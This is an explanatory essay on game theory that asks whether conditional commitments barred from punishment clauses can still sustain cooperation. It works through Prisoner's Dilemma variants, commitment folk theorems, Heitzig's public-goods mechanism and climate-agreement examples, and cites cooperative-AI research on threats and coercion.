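# Conditional commitments without punishment clauses: whether they sustain cooperation and whether they can be enforced

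## What is a commitment without a punishment clause?

A conditional commitment is a binding statement of what an agent will do, depending on what others do or have committed to do. For example, a firm might sign a contract to deliver goods once the buyer pays, or a state might join a treaty under which its duties begin once enough other states have joined. The agents can be people, firms, governments or computer programs. They can use conditional commitments to offer cooperation in return for cooperation, or to threaten harm if they do not get what they want.

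What an agent can commit to depends on the device it uses. Courts enforce some clauses and not others, and a format for computer contracts cannot express some conditions. A commitment language is the set of commitments that a device, contract system or program format allows. From here on, a restricted language is one that allows offers of cooperation but not threats. This restriction seems to have no established name, but parts of the idea appear in the economics of public goods, bargaining theory and research on cooperation among AI systems.

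### Why a promise needs a condition

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every agent under every combination of actions. An agent's payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for that agent, with higher numbers better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents, here Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

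If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. This makes mutual defection a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, points out that better communication would not help, because the agents already know everything about the game but have no way to bind themselves to cooperate.

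The commitment also has to be conditional. If Row binds itself to cooperate no matter what, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it defects and Row gets 0, which is worse than if Row had promised nothing. If Row instead binds itself to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect if Column defects, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues use this contrast to explain why conditional commitments are much more powerful than unconditional ones, and also harder to construct, since the agent has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

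When two agents make their actions depend on each other's, their commitments may fit more than one outcome or none. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, define a conditional strategy as a function from the other agents' actions to one's own, and give the example of two people planning a holiday. If each will go exactly when the other goes, their commitments fit both going and both staying at home. If one will go only with the other, and the other will go only alone, no outcome fits. A commitment language needs a procedure for such cases. Bastianello and Ismail select the outcome that is best for everyone if there is one, and in their basic model they otherwise give every agent the worst payoff in the game. Giving everyone the worst payoff is convenient for proving theorems, but it amounts to a punishment built into the procedure. A restricted language would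 instead have to return the agents to where they would have been without commitments.

Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as a real example of a conditional promise. American states that join it commit to giving all their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, if enough other states make the same commitment. Until then, a member state can keep awarding its votes as before.

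### Adding a way to do harm

The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma cannot show what a restricted language leaves out, because defecting is the worst that either agent can do to the other. This example therefore adds a third action, Attack. An agent that is attacked gets −3 whatever it does. An agent that attacks without being attacked gets −1. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column attacks |
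|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −1 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −1 |
| Row attacks | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −3, −3 |

Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium. So is mutual attack, because an agent under attack gets −3 whatever it does. But attacking never gives an agent a higher payoff than defecting, and it gives a lower one whenever the other agent does not attack. Mutual defection is therefore the sensible prediction for agents who cannot commit. It is the default outcome, the one that occurs if no agreement is reached, and defecting is each agent's default action.

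Now take a commitment by Row to cooperate if Column cooperates. This much is conditional cooperation, and it is incomplete, because it leaves open what Row does if Column refuses. Row might defect. Column, defecting as well, then gets 1, exactly what it would have had if nobody had committed to anything. This is withholding: returning to one's default action when a condition is not met. Row might instead attack, in which case Column gets −3, four points below the default outcome. A part of a commitment that would leave another agent worse off than in the default outcome if a condition is not met is a punishment clause. (Game theorists often call a return to defection a punishment as well. The narrower usage is needed here because everything turns on whether the other agent falls below the default.)

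Column cooperates under either version, since 3 is better than both 1 and −3. When both agents cooperate, each gets 3 and the attack never happens, so an observer who sees only the outcome can't tell which commitment Row made.

Row can threaten to attack without promising to cooperate. Suppose Row commits to defect if Column cooperates and to attack if Column does anything else. Column gets 0 by cooperating and −3 otherwise, so it cooperates, and Row gets 5. This leaves Column worse off than if Row had never been able to commit. Row can't force this outcome by withholding cooperation, because the worst it can then commit to is defecting, and Column can always defect too and get 1.

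### Threats and promises

Much of the theory of commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all. The seller can see this and must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling argues that the power to constrain someone else may depend on the power to bind oneself.

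If a buyer insists on tough terms and the seller refuses, there is no sale and the seller still has the house. This is withholding, which a language without punishment clauses would permit. Removing those clauses therefore doesn't end disputes over how to divide the gain.

A set of lecture notes on *credible commitments* gives the usual definitions: a threat is a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to benefit one who acts in accordance with them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that a promise requires a sacrifice from its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat requires one when it fails. In the three-action game, if Row promises to cooperate in return for cooperation and Column accepts, Row gets 3 instead of the 5 it could have taken. If Column declines, Row defects and has lost nothing. If Row instead makes the extortionate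 threat and it succeeds, Row gets 5 without giving anything up. If the threat fails, Row must carry out an attack that leaves it with −1, two points below the default.

As Schelling says, an agent therefore has good reason to keep its promises small but less reason to keep its threats small, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. The main reason to limit a threat is the risk that it fails. Suppose Row's threat fails with probability P, perhaps because Column misunderstands it. Row's expected payoff is then 5(1 − P) − P, or 5 − 6P, which beats the default payoff of 1 as long as P is below two thirds. An offer of mutual cooperation that was sure to succeed would give Row 3, which is better than the threat only if P is above one third. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and can make either commitment would therefore have to be fairly pessimistic about its threat before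 it preferred to cooperate.

Schelling gives reasons to doubt that a restricted language can be written simply by allowing promises and banning threats. In one of his games, Column has an option worth 5 to it if nobody makes any commitments. Row threatens a response that would cut the value of that option to 1. The threat alone fails, because Column expects 0 from its other option. So Row adds a promise that raises the other option to 4, and Column takes it. The promise makes the threat effective, and Column ends up one point worse off than if Row had been unable to make it. Schelling concludes that threats and promises are best thought of as aspects of one tactic, and that people can tell them apart only in simple cases.

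Ransomware has the same structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data once the victim pays. Restoring the data leaves the victim better off only compared with their position after the attack.

### The restriction as two rules

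A workable restriction therefore has to refer to a baseline. It has two separate rules. Under the no-harm rule, an agent may commit only to actions that are at least as good for the others as its default action. Under the monotonicity rule, an agent's contribution may not fall when others contribute more.

The effect on the three-action game is easy to count. A commitment by Row has to specify a response to each of Column's three actions, and there are three possible responses each time, which makes 27 commitments. The no-harm rule removes all those in which Row ever attacks, leaving 8. Cooperating passes the test, because it is at least as good for Column as defecting whatever Column does. To apply the monotonicity rule, rank the actions by contribution, with Attack lowest and Cooperate highest. Four of the 8 commitments also satisfy this rule:

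- defect whatever Column does;
- cooperate only if Column cooperates;
- cooperate unless Column attacks;
- cooperate whatever Column does.

The no-harm rule guarantees each agent a minimum payoff. Column can always get at least 1 by defecting, because Row can't commit to anything worse for Column than defecting in return. In the unrestricted language, the minimum is −3. The rule restricts only commitments, so Row could still attack without having committed to it. But Row would have no reason to, since after a refusal it gets 1 by defecting and −1 by attacking. Column can therefore ignore a threat that Row has not committed to, at least in a single encounter between agents who know each other's payoffs.

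The monotonicity rule excludes commitments such as cooperating when Column defects and defecting when Column cooperates, which does Column no harm relative to the default but rewards it for defecting. The rule also ensures that some outcome is consistent with all the commitments. One can be found by starting every agent at its highest contribution and repeatedly lowering each contribution to what that agent's commitment allows given the others. Since a cut by one agent can never cause another to raise its contribution, the levels only go down, and they settle at the largest combination consistent with all the commitments. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a mechanism of this kind for states. Each state may submit any weakly increasing function linking its own actions to those of the others, and the largest feasible combination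 of actions determines what each state must do.

A monotone commitment can still include punishment. A commitment to cooperate if Column cooperates and to attack otherwise is monotone, because the contribution it requires never falls as Column contributes more. Of the 27 commitments, 10 are monotone, and 6 of those include an attack. The climate proposal covers import tariffs that depend on how much the supplying country cuts its emissions, and a tariff that falls as that country cuts more is also monotone. Whether it is a punishment depends on what the tariff would have been without an agreement, which states may well dispute.

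### Why anyone would want this

The case for the restriction is that a device that can secure promises can usually secure threats too. Schelling treats a commitment as a way of visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs, for example by accepting a fine for breaking one's word. To make Row's promise believable, the fine must exceed the 5 − 3 = 2 that Row would gain by defecting on a cooperating Column. To make Row's extortionate threat believable, it must exceed the 1 − (−1) = 2 that Row would gain by letting a defiant Column off. A fine of 3 makes both credible. The two thresholds are equal because of the payoffs in this example, but a large enough fine will back either kind of commitment in any game.

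Dafoe and colleagues, discussing the downsides of cooperative AI, argue that the ability to commit is often essential for making credible promises, and for making credible threats as well. They also warn against treating coercion as separate from cooperation, because punishment often plays a critical part in sustaining cooperation. Their leading example is the legal contract, in which each party agrees to be punished if it breaches. This example is less of a problem for a restricted language than it may seem, because a punishment clause is aimed at an agent who has agreed to nothing. The parties to a contract accept the penalty in advance, as security for their own promises, and someone who declines to sign never faces it.

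They are still cautiously optimistic. They suggest that when everyone gets better at coercion, the effects will tend to cancel out, while gains in the ability to cooperate add up. They concede that this argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth, but Attack in the running example destroys wealth. If Row and Column both commit to the extortionate threat at the same time, the only outcome consistent with both commitments is mutual attack, which gives each player −3.

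Hammond and colleagues worry about much the same thing, and call credible commitment "dual-use". They also warn of error, citing Perimeter, the Soviet system also called Dead Hand, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer give the order. Such a commitment deters only to the extent that people cannot call it off, which is also why a false alarm is so dangerous. Withholding can also be triggered by mistake. If Row's device misreads a cooperating Column as a defector, Row defects and Column gets 0, one point below the default. With a punishment clause, the same error leaves Column with −3.

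Neither Dafoe and colleagues nor Hammond and colleagues propose a restricted language in their discussions of commitment and coercion. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether commitment devices that need the consent of several parties might favour cooperation over coercion, but leave the question open. Hammond and colleagues say that someone should specify which kinds of commitments to permit and in which domains, but they do not do so themselves. Their more specific suggestions concern reputation systems, ways for agents to inspect or simulate one another, and human control over high-stakes decisions.

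They also raise a difficulty for any such list: commitments can protect against threats, as when a government refuses on principle to negotiate with terrorists. The two rules allow some protective commitments. If Column has committed to cooperate only if Row does, an extortionate threat earns Row −1, while cooperating earns it 3. To deter the threat, Column must commit first and Row must know about it. But the no-harm rule bars Column from committing to answer an attack with an attack, even though doing so would cut the attacker's payoff from −1 to −3 and leave Column's at −3.

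## Which agreements survive when punishment is removed?

If punishment clauses are allowed, two agents can sustain almost any agreement. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove in *A commitment folk theorem* that two agents with a rich enough set of conditional commitments can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least its minimax payoff. An outcome is sustained if it results from a Nash equilibrium in the choice of commitments, meaning that neither agent would gain by submitting a different one. An agent's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) calls what the others do to hold it there a "punishment strategy".

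The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where patient agents can sustain the same range of payoffs because they can respond to a breach in later rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), presents conditional commitments as a way to get this result in a game that agents play only once. Because there are no later rounds, the commitments themselves have to specify the response to a refusal.

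### How the commitments avoid circularity

Commitments that respond to each other's actions may fit several outcomes or none, as with the two people planning a holiday in the previous section. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

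Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other agent's commitment rather than on the resulting action. They call anything that can do this a device, which could be a lawyer, an advertisement or a computer program. Row picks a device from one list and Column from another, and a fixed table gives one pair of actions for each pair of devices, so there is always exactly one outcome. For the shops, an advertisement could consist of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both end up selling at $450.

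Another of their examples is a divorce in which the spouses face the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards a tough one. If both have flexible lawyers, a spouse who switches to a tough one makes the other side's lawyer aggressive too, and so gains nothing. This conditional cooperation is backed only by the threat of withholding cooperation, because both spouses would have chosen aggression without lawyers.

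Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary. Each agent can decline to use a device and choose an action directly. The other agent's device can then detect that the agent declined, but not which action it chose. This gives the agent limited protection, since a device can still attack anyone who declines.

### Where the punishment comes in

In the proof of the theorem, each device has three parts: a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If both agents submit the same plan, the devices carry it out. If the plans differ or either agent declines to submit one, each device plays its fall-back action.

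The numbers the agents pick are for plans that involve chance. Suppose two agents can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. No single outcome gives both agents more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who gives way gives each an average of 5. To toss the coin without a referee, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. As long as one agent picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the other agent can't change the odds.

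In the equilibria that Kalai and colleagues construct, each agent's fall-back action is a punishment that holds the other to its minimax payoff. An agent that submits a different plan, or none, therefore gets at most that payoff, so it has no reason to deviate if the equilibrium plan gives it at least as much.

In the three-action game from the previous section, the minimax payoff is −3, which an agent gets when it is attacked. This is also the lowest payoff in the game, so all nine outcomes, including mutual attack, meet the theorem's condition.

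Suppose both agents submit a plan in which Row cooperates and Column defects, which gives Row 0 and Column 5, with Attack as the fall-back. If Row submits anything else, Column's device attacks and Row gets −3, so Row does better by accepting the plan. Column has no reason to change its commitment, because 5 is the highest payoff in the game. The two commitments are therefore in equilibrium, even though Row would get 1 if neither agent could commit. This is the extortion from the previous section with the roles reversed, and it would again fail if Column could only fall back on defecting.

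Bastianello and Ismail prove a similar theorem for two agents whose commitments respond to actions. Their proof also has each agent answer a deviation with the action that is worst for the other. In their model, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game if the commitments are inconsistent. With four or more agents, this rule is enough to sustain every combination of actions, including those that leave an agent below its minimax payoff, because the agents can choose commitments that become inconsistent as soon as one of them deviates.

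### Commitments to contribute more than the default

In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, Heitzig (2025) studies a mechanism for providing public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have contributed. The mechanism satisfies both rules of the restricted language. Each agent chooses how much to contribute and has a default contribution that is best for it whatever the others do. Any increase above that default makes the contributor worse off and leaves the others at least as well off as before.

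The mechanism measures each agent's action as its contribution above the default. If agent i contributes qᵢ and its default is qᵢ⁰, its action is aᵢ = qᵢ − qᵢ⁰, which must be zero or more. This constraint implements the no-harm rule, because an agent cannot use the language to threaten to contribute less than its default.

Each agent then submits a conditional commitment function, which gives the most that the agent will contribute above its default for each combination of extra contributions by the others. Under the monotonicity rule, agents can choose any function that never decreases when the others contribute more.

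Once the mechanism has everyone's functions, it selects the largest feasible combination of contributions. A combination is feasible if no agent contributes more than its function allows given what the others contribute (aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every agent i). Here aᵢ is the agent's extra contribution, cᵢ is its function, and a₋ᵢ stands for the extra contributions of the others. At least one combination is always feasible, since agents can contribute nothing extra. In the largest one, every agent contributes at least as much as in any other feasible combination.

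The previous section found this combination by lowering contributions step by step from the top. Heitzig's proof that it exists instead builds it up from smaller feasible combinations. Suppose that extra contributions of 3 and 1 are feasible for agents 1 and 2, and so are contributions of 2 and 2. Agent 1 is willing to contribute 3 when agent 2 contributes only 1, so it is also willing when agent 2 contributes 2. Agent 2 is willing to contribute 2 when agent 1 contributes 2, so it is also willing when agent 1 contributes 3. Contributions of 3 and 2 are therefore feasible. The proof applies the same reasoning to the highest level that each agent reaches in any feasible combination. It also needs an upper limit on contributions. If two agents each promise to match whatever the other contributes, every pair of equal contributions is feasible, so without a limit there is no largest pair.

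Selecting the largest combination matters because mutual conditions can usually also be met by doing nothing. Heitzig illustrates this with the package of concessions that governments agreed on at the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn. In his reconstruction, the United States would have cut its oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would have cut tariffs if Germany raised its economic growth, and Germany would have raised its growth if Britain cut tariffs. Britain would have cut tariffs if Japan raised its growth and reduced its trade surplus, Japan would have raised its growth if Canada raised its own, and Canada would have done so if the United States acted on oil and inflation. Only the American promise on inflation and the Japanese promise on the trade surplus were unconditional. The other promises form a circle, so they are also consistent with nobody making any of those concessions. The mechanism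 would have produced the whole package because it selects the largest outcome.

Heitzig also considers the reverse design, which selects the smallest combination that meets everyone's commitments. If agents use simple all-or-nothing commitments, no equilibrium of that design leads to any extra contributions.

### An example with two contributors

Suppose two agents contribute q₁ and q₂, and agent i's payoff is q₁ + q₂ − qᵢ²/2. Both agents benefit from the total contribution, and each loses qᵢ²/2 by making its own. Each extra unit brings an agent a benefit of 1 and a loss of about qᵢ, so it contributes 1 whatever the other does. Both then get 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5, which is the default payoff. If both contribute 2, each gets 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and no other combination gives a higher combined payoff.

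Neither agent would contribute 2 unconditionally. If agent 2 did so, agent 1 could contribute 1 and get 2.5. But each can submit what Heitzig calls a canonical commitment, of the form "my target if you meet yours, otherwise nothing extra". Here, each agent promises to contribute 2 if the other contributes at least 2, and 1 otherwise. Contributions of 1 each and 2 each are both consistent with these commitments, and the mechanism selects the larger.

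Agent 1 cannot do better by submitting something else. If it still offers at least 2 in return for 2, agent 2 contributes exactly 2, so any increase in agent 1's own contribution only lowers agent 1's payoff. If it offers less than 2, it does not meet agent 2's condition, and agent 2 contributes 1. The best agent 1 can then do is contribute 1 as well, for a payoff of 1.5.

Agent 2's fall-back of contributing 1 needs no enforcement here, because agent 2 would choose it anyway once the deal is off. The device only has to bind agent 2 to contribute 2 when agent 1 has done its part, since agent 2 would otherwise be tempted to contribute only 1. Column's fall-back on Attack in the three-action game does need enforcement, because Column would not attack unless it had bound itself to.

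### Every outcome above the default payoffs

Heitzig's Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any number of agents, a combination of contributions is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the mechanism exactly when it gives every agent at least its default payoff.

One half of the proof shows that no equilibrium can leave an agent below its default payoff. An agent below that payoff could instead submit a function that offers nothing extra whatever the others do. It would then contribute its default amount, and the others would contribute at least theirs, because the language allows nothing lower. Its payoff would be at least the default payoff, so it would gain by switching, which means the original commitments were not an equilibrium.

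The other half shows that agents can sustain every outcome that passes the test. Pick any combination of contributions that gives everyone at least the default payoff, and let each agent submit the canonical commitment with these contributions as the targets. The mechanism selects exactly this combination, since nobody offers more than its target. If one agent changes its commitment, there are two possibilities:

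- It still offers at least its target when the others meet theirs. The others then contribute their targets and no more, so the agent contributes as much as before or more and gets nothing extra in return.
- It offers less than its target. The others' conditions then fail and they all return to their defaults. The agent gets at most its default payoff, which is no better than what it had.

So no agent gains by changing its commitment, which completes the proof.

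In the two-contributor example, agent i's payoff is 1.5 + aⱼ − aᵢ²/2, where aⱼ is the other agent's extra contribution. An agreement survives if both agents get at least their default payoff of 1.5, which means a₂ must be at least a₁²/2 and a₁ at least a₂²/2. These conditions allow quite unequal deals. If agent 1 contributes about 2.26 in total (a₁ ≈ 1.26) and agent 2 about 1.79 (a₂ ≈ 0.79), agent 1 gets exactly its default payoff while agent 2 gets 2.44.

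Agents can sustain every Pareto-efficient combination of contributions that gives everyone at least their default payoff. A combination is Pareto-efficient if no change would benefit one agent without hurting another. Heitzig says agents can sustain all such combinations, but contributions of 3 and 1.5 in the example are an exception. They are Pareto-efficient, but agent 1 gets 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, so it would do better to offer nothing extra.

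### The folk theorem with a higher floor

Theorem 1 is essentially the ordinary folk theorem applied to a smaller game, one without the actions below the default. Among the actions that remain, an agent's default is the worst it can do to the others. The most the others can do to punish an agent is therefore to return to their own defaults, and its best response is to do the same. In the smaller game, the minimax payoff and the default payoff are the same. (Theorem 1 covers only agreements on definite contributions. Lotteries like the coin toss above would add averages of these payoffs.)

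The restriction therefore removes only outcomes that leave someone worse off than with no commitments. Any outcome that everyone prefers to the default is still available, at least in games like those Heitzig studies. This requires that each agent has a default action that is best for it whatever the others do, and that extra contributions never harm anyone else.

Removing punishment rules out no agreements when the default is already the harshest thing an agent can do. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is both the default and the worst that either agent can do to the other, so the minimax and default payoffs are both 1. In the game where agents fight or give way, fighting is each agent's best action whatever the other does and also its harshest, so both payoffs are 2. The agents can still agree to toss a coin, because the threat of returning to fighting is enough to back up the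 agreement.

In the three-action game, the floor rises from −3 to 1. The outcome that gave Row 0 and Column 5 disappears, along with its mirror image and every outcome that involves an attack. The only outcomes left are mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and lotteries that give each agent at least 1 on average. In one such lottery, both agents cooperate a third of the time, and Column defects while Row cooperates the rest of the time. Row then gets 1 on average and Column gets about 4.33.

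The two-contributor game also changes if agents can commit to contribute less than their defaults. Agent 2 could then threaten to contribute nothing. Agent 1's best response would be to contribute 1, which would leave it with 1 − ½ = 0.5 instead of 1.5. Carrying out the threat would lower agent 2's own payoff by half a point, so it would need a binding commitment to make the threat believable. With one, it could push agent 1 into agreements worth only 0.5 to agent 1 and up to 3.11 to itself.

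The table shows the lowest payoff an agent can get in an agreement between rational agents, and the highest payoff the other agent can get, with lotteries allowed.

| Game | Lowest payoff, unrestricted | Lowest payoff, restricted | Highest payoff, unrestricted | Highest payoff, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Fight or give way | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with Attack | −3 | 1 | 5 | 4.33 |
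| Two contributors | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.11 | 2.44 |

A higher floor can exclude the outcome with the highest total payoff. Suppose that each unit contributed is worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, with the same costs as before. The default contributions are 1 and 2, which give the agents 2.5 and 4. The total is highest when both contribute 3, but agent 1 then gets only 1.5, while agent 2 gets 7.5. Agent 2 could secure this outcome by threatening to contribute nothing, since agent 1 would then get only 0.5. In the restricted language, agent 1 would refuse and keep its 2.5. The agents could still reach the outcome if agent 2 could transfer at least 1 to agent 1 out of the 3.5 it gains. Without such transfers, the restriction lowers the total payoff but leaves agent 1 better off.

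### Contracts that lapse unless everyone agrees

A language can also exclude punishment by making contracts void unless everybody accepts them. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) studies contracts that take effect if they agree with each other and otherwise leave every agent free to act as it likes. For example, a firm in a cartel cannot commit to cut its price to zero to punish a firm that stays out. An agent then accepts a contract only if it expects at least what it would get without one, so the floor is again the default payoff.

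In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use the same principle in a protocol for learning agents. Each agent proposes an action, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The plan binds the agents only if all of them commit. Because each agent only has to accept or reject the plan, it need not reveal its whole strategy or set conditions that depend on other agents' conditions. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of this protocol in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

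The idea predates both papers. According to Kalai and colleagues, *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that agents who act through delegates can sustain any combination of definite actions that improves on some Nash equilibrium in definite actions. Kalai and colleagues object that this result is of little use in games where every equilibrium involves chance. They describe a game in which one agent wants to match the other's style and the other wants to differ, so each has to choose at random. Withholding is still possible there, but the device has to fall back on a random choice and keep it hidden, because the other agent's device could always pick the best response if it could read the choice in advance.

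Cancelling the contract guarantees the default payoff only if the agents would then play the default. Celik and Peters assume that the game without contracts has a single equilibrium, or that something determines which one the agents will play. The three-action game has two equilibria, mutual defection and mutual attack. If both agents expected an attack after a failed negotiation, Row would accept the plan that gives it 0 even though the contract contained no threat. Mutual attack is not a sensible prediction in that game, but agents could disagree about the default in games with several plausible equilibria.

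The default can also shift when agents have private information. In Celik and Peters's example, two firms negotiate over a cartel, and each knows only its own costs. Firm 1's cost per unit is 48 or 56, firm 2's is 52 or 80, and each possibility is equally likely. The market price is 80 minus the firms' total output. By their formulas, with no negotiation, firm 1 would expect a profit of 196 with the lower cost and 100 with the higher one.

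Suppose firm 1 refuses to join. If firm 2 takes the refusal as a sign of high costs, it produces more, and firm 1's expected profit falls to about 188 or 94. Firm 2's contract offer may also reveal something about its own costs. Firm 2 knows what firm 1 has learned and adjusts its output accordingly, and in the case that Celik and Peters work out, firm 1's expected profit falls further, to 186 or 94.0. So refusing can leave a firm a few per cent worse off than if nobody had proposed a cartel, even though no contract contains a punishment. A rule about the content of commitments can't prevent this, because the loss comes from the firms' beliefs about each other.

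The floor protects only the parties to an agreement. In the cartel example, customers would pay more if the firms agreed to restrict output. Promises to match any competitor's price can also lead all sellers to charge the monopoly price, as Kalai and colleagues mention, without any seller having to threaten anyone.

### Agreements that waste some of the gains

Agents who are guaranteed at least the default payoff may still get no more than that. In the three-action game, if Column commits to defect whatever Row does, Row can do no better than defect, so the default outcome is still an equilibrium. The same is true of the two-contributor game if neither agent offers anything extra.

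Agents can also settle on agreements that are better than the default but still poor. Suppose each promises to contribute 1.5 if the other does. Both get 1.875, less than the 2 they could have had. Neither can improve on this alone, because the other won't contribute more than 1.5 whatever it is offered. Agents can even agree to contribute too much. If each promises to contribute 3 if the other does, both get 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, no more than they would get without an agreement. Yet neither gains by offering less than 3, because the other would then return to its default, leaving the first with at most 1.5.

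The agents may also fail to agree at all. Kalai and colleagues compare choosing a commitment to visiting an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. Suppose that agent 1 offers to contribute 2 in return for 2, while agent 2 offers about 1.79 in return for 2.26. Either offer would produce an agreement if the other agent made a matching one, but these two don't match, so neither condition is met and both agents get 1.5. Kalai and colleagues expect that people who can talk beforehand will often settle on the same contract, even if nothing they say is binding.

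The same inefficient outcomes are also equilibria when agents can threaten each other, as are some outcomes that are worse than the default. The inefficient outcomes persist because each agent can change only its own commitment. Two agents stuck at 1.5 each would both gain by moving to 2 together, and Heitzig's second theorem uses such joint changes to rule out the inefficient outcomes.

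## When does cooperation need a threat?

In the games Heitzig studies, agents who give up punishment clauses lose only the agreements that leave someone worse off than under the default. Some of those agreements would produce much more in total than the default, but agents can often still reach them if the winners can compensate the losers.

### An agent with nothing to withhold

Suppose a factory can pollute a river that its neighbour uses. If the factory pollutes, it gets 4 and the neighbour gets 0. If it abates, it gets 3 and the neighbour gets 5. Abatement would raise the total from 4 to 8, but the factory has no reason to choose it.

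Conditional cooperation doesn't help the neighbour, because it has nothing to withhold that matters to the factory.

Suppose the neighbour can block the factory's access road, which would reduce the factory's payoff by 3 and the neighbour's by 1. If the neighbour commits to block the road unless the factory abates, the factory gets 1 by polluting and 3 by abating, so it abates. This threat secures the whole gain, but it leaves the factory one point below its default payoff, so the no-harm rule forbids it.

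The neighbour could instead commit to pay the factory p for abatement, which would give the factory 3 + p and the neighbour 5 − p. Any payment between 1 and 5 leaves both at least as well off as before. With a payment of 2, for example, the factory gets 5 and the neighbour 3. The total is 8 with either a payment or a successful threat, but it falls to 0 if the factory defies the threat and the neighbour carries it out.

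This problem is easy to miss in results about efficiency. Oechssler (2026) proves in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* that agents who repeatedly revise their conditional commitments in a certain way end up at Pareto-efficient outcomes. His proof allows for agents who do not care what the others contribute, and he assumes that these agents always take the action they like best. The factory is such an agent, so it would go on polluting. The outcome would still be Pareto-efficient, because abatement without a payment would make the factory worse off.

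### A climate agreement that one country would refuse

Heitzig gives an example in which three countries reduce their emissions by q₁, q₂ and q₃. Country i's payoff is βᵢQ − qᵢ²/(2γᵢ), where Q is the total reduction. The damage factors β are 1, 1.5 and 2, so country 3 benefits most from each unit of reduction. The cost coefficients γ are 2, 1 and 1.5. A higher γ means lower costs, so country 1 can cut emissions most cheaply.

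With no agreement, each country cuts emissions until the cost of another unit, qᵢ/γᵢ, equals its own benefit, βᵢ. The cuts are then 2, 1.5 and 3, which add up to 6.5. The default payoffs are:

- 6.5 − 2²/4 = 5.5 for country 1;
- 1.5 × 6.5 − 1.5²/2 = 8.625 for country 2;
- 2 × 6.5 − 3²/3 = 10 for country 3.

To maximise the total payoff, each country would have to count the benefit to all three, which is 4.5 per unit. The cuts would then be 9, 4.5 and 6.75, for a total of 20.25. Country 2's payoff would rise to 20.25 and country 3's to about 25.31, but country 1, which would make the largest cut and benefit least from the total, would get 20.25 − 9²/4 = 0.

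Heitzig writes that the mechanism can sustain this outcome in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, though not in one that is also stable against joint deviations. But by his own numbers, Country 1 gets at least 5.5 if it offers no extra reductions. Theorem 1 is correct and rules out the outcome even in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so his comment on the example is a slip.

The restriction reduces total welfare surprisingly little here. The table compares the default and the welfare maximum with the agreement that has the highest total welfare among those country 1 would accept.

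| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.5 | 8.63 | 10 | 24.13 |
| Highest total | 0 | 20.25 | 25.31 | 45.56 |
| Highest total that country 1 would accept | 5.5 | 17.69 | 21.68 | 44.87 |

The acceptable agreement achieves about 97% of the possible gain. Country 1 cuts its emissions by about 7.46 instead of 9, while the other two raise their cuts slightly, to 4.78 and 7.17. Heitzig points out that shifting contributions from one agent to another can serve as a transfer between them, and works perfectly as one if each extra unit always costs the same. In this example extra units become more expensive, so the total falls by about 0.7.

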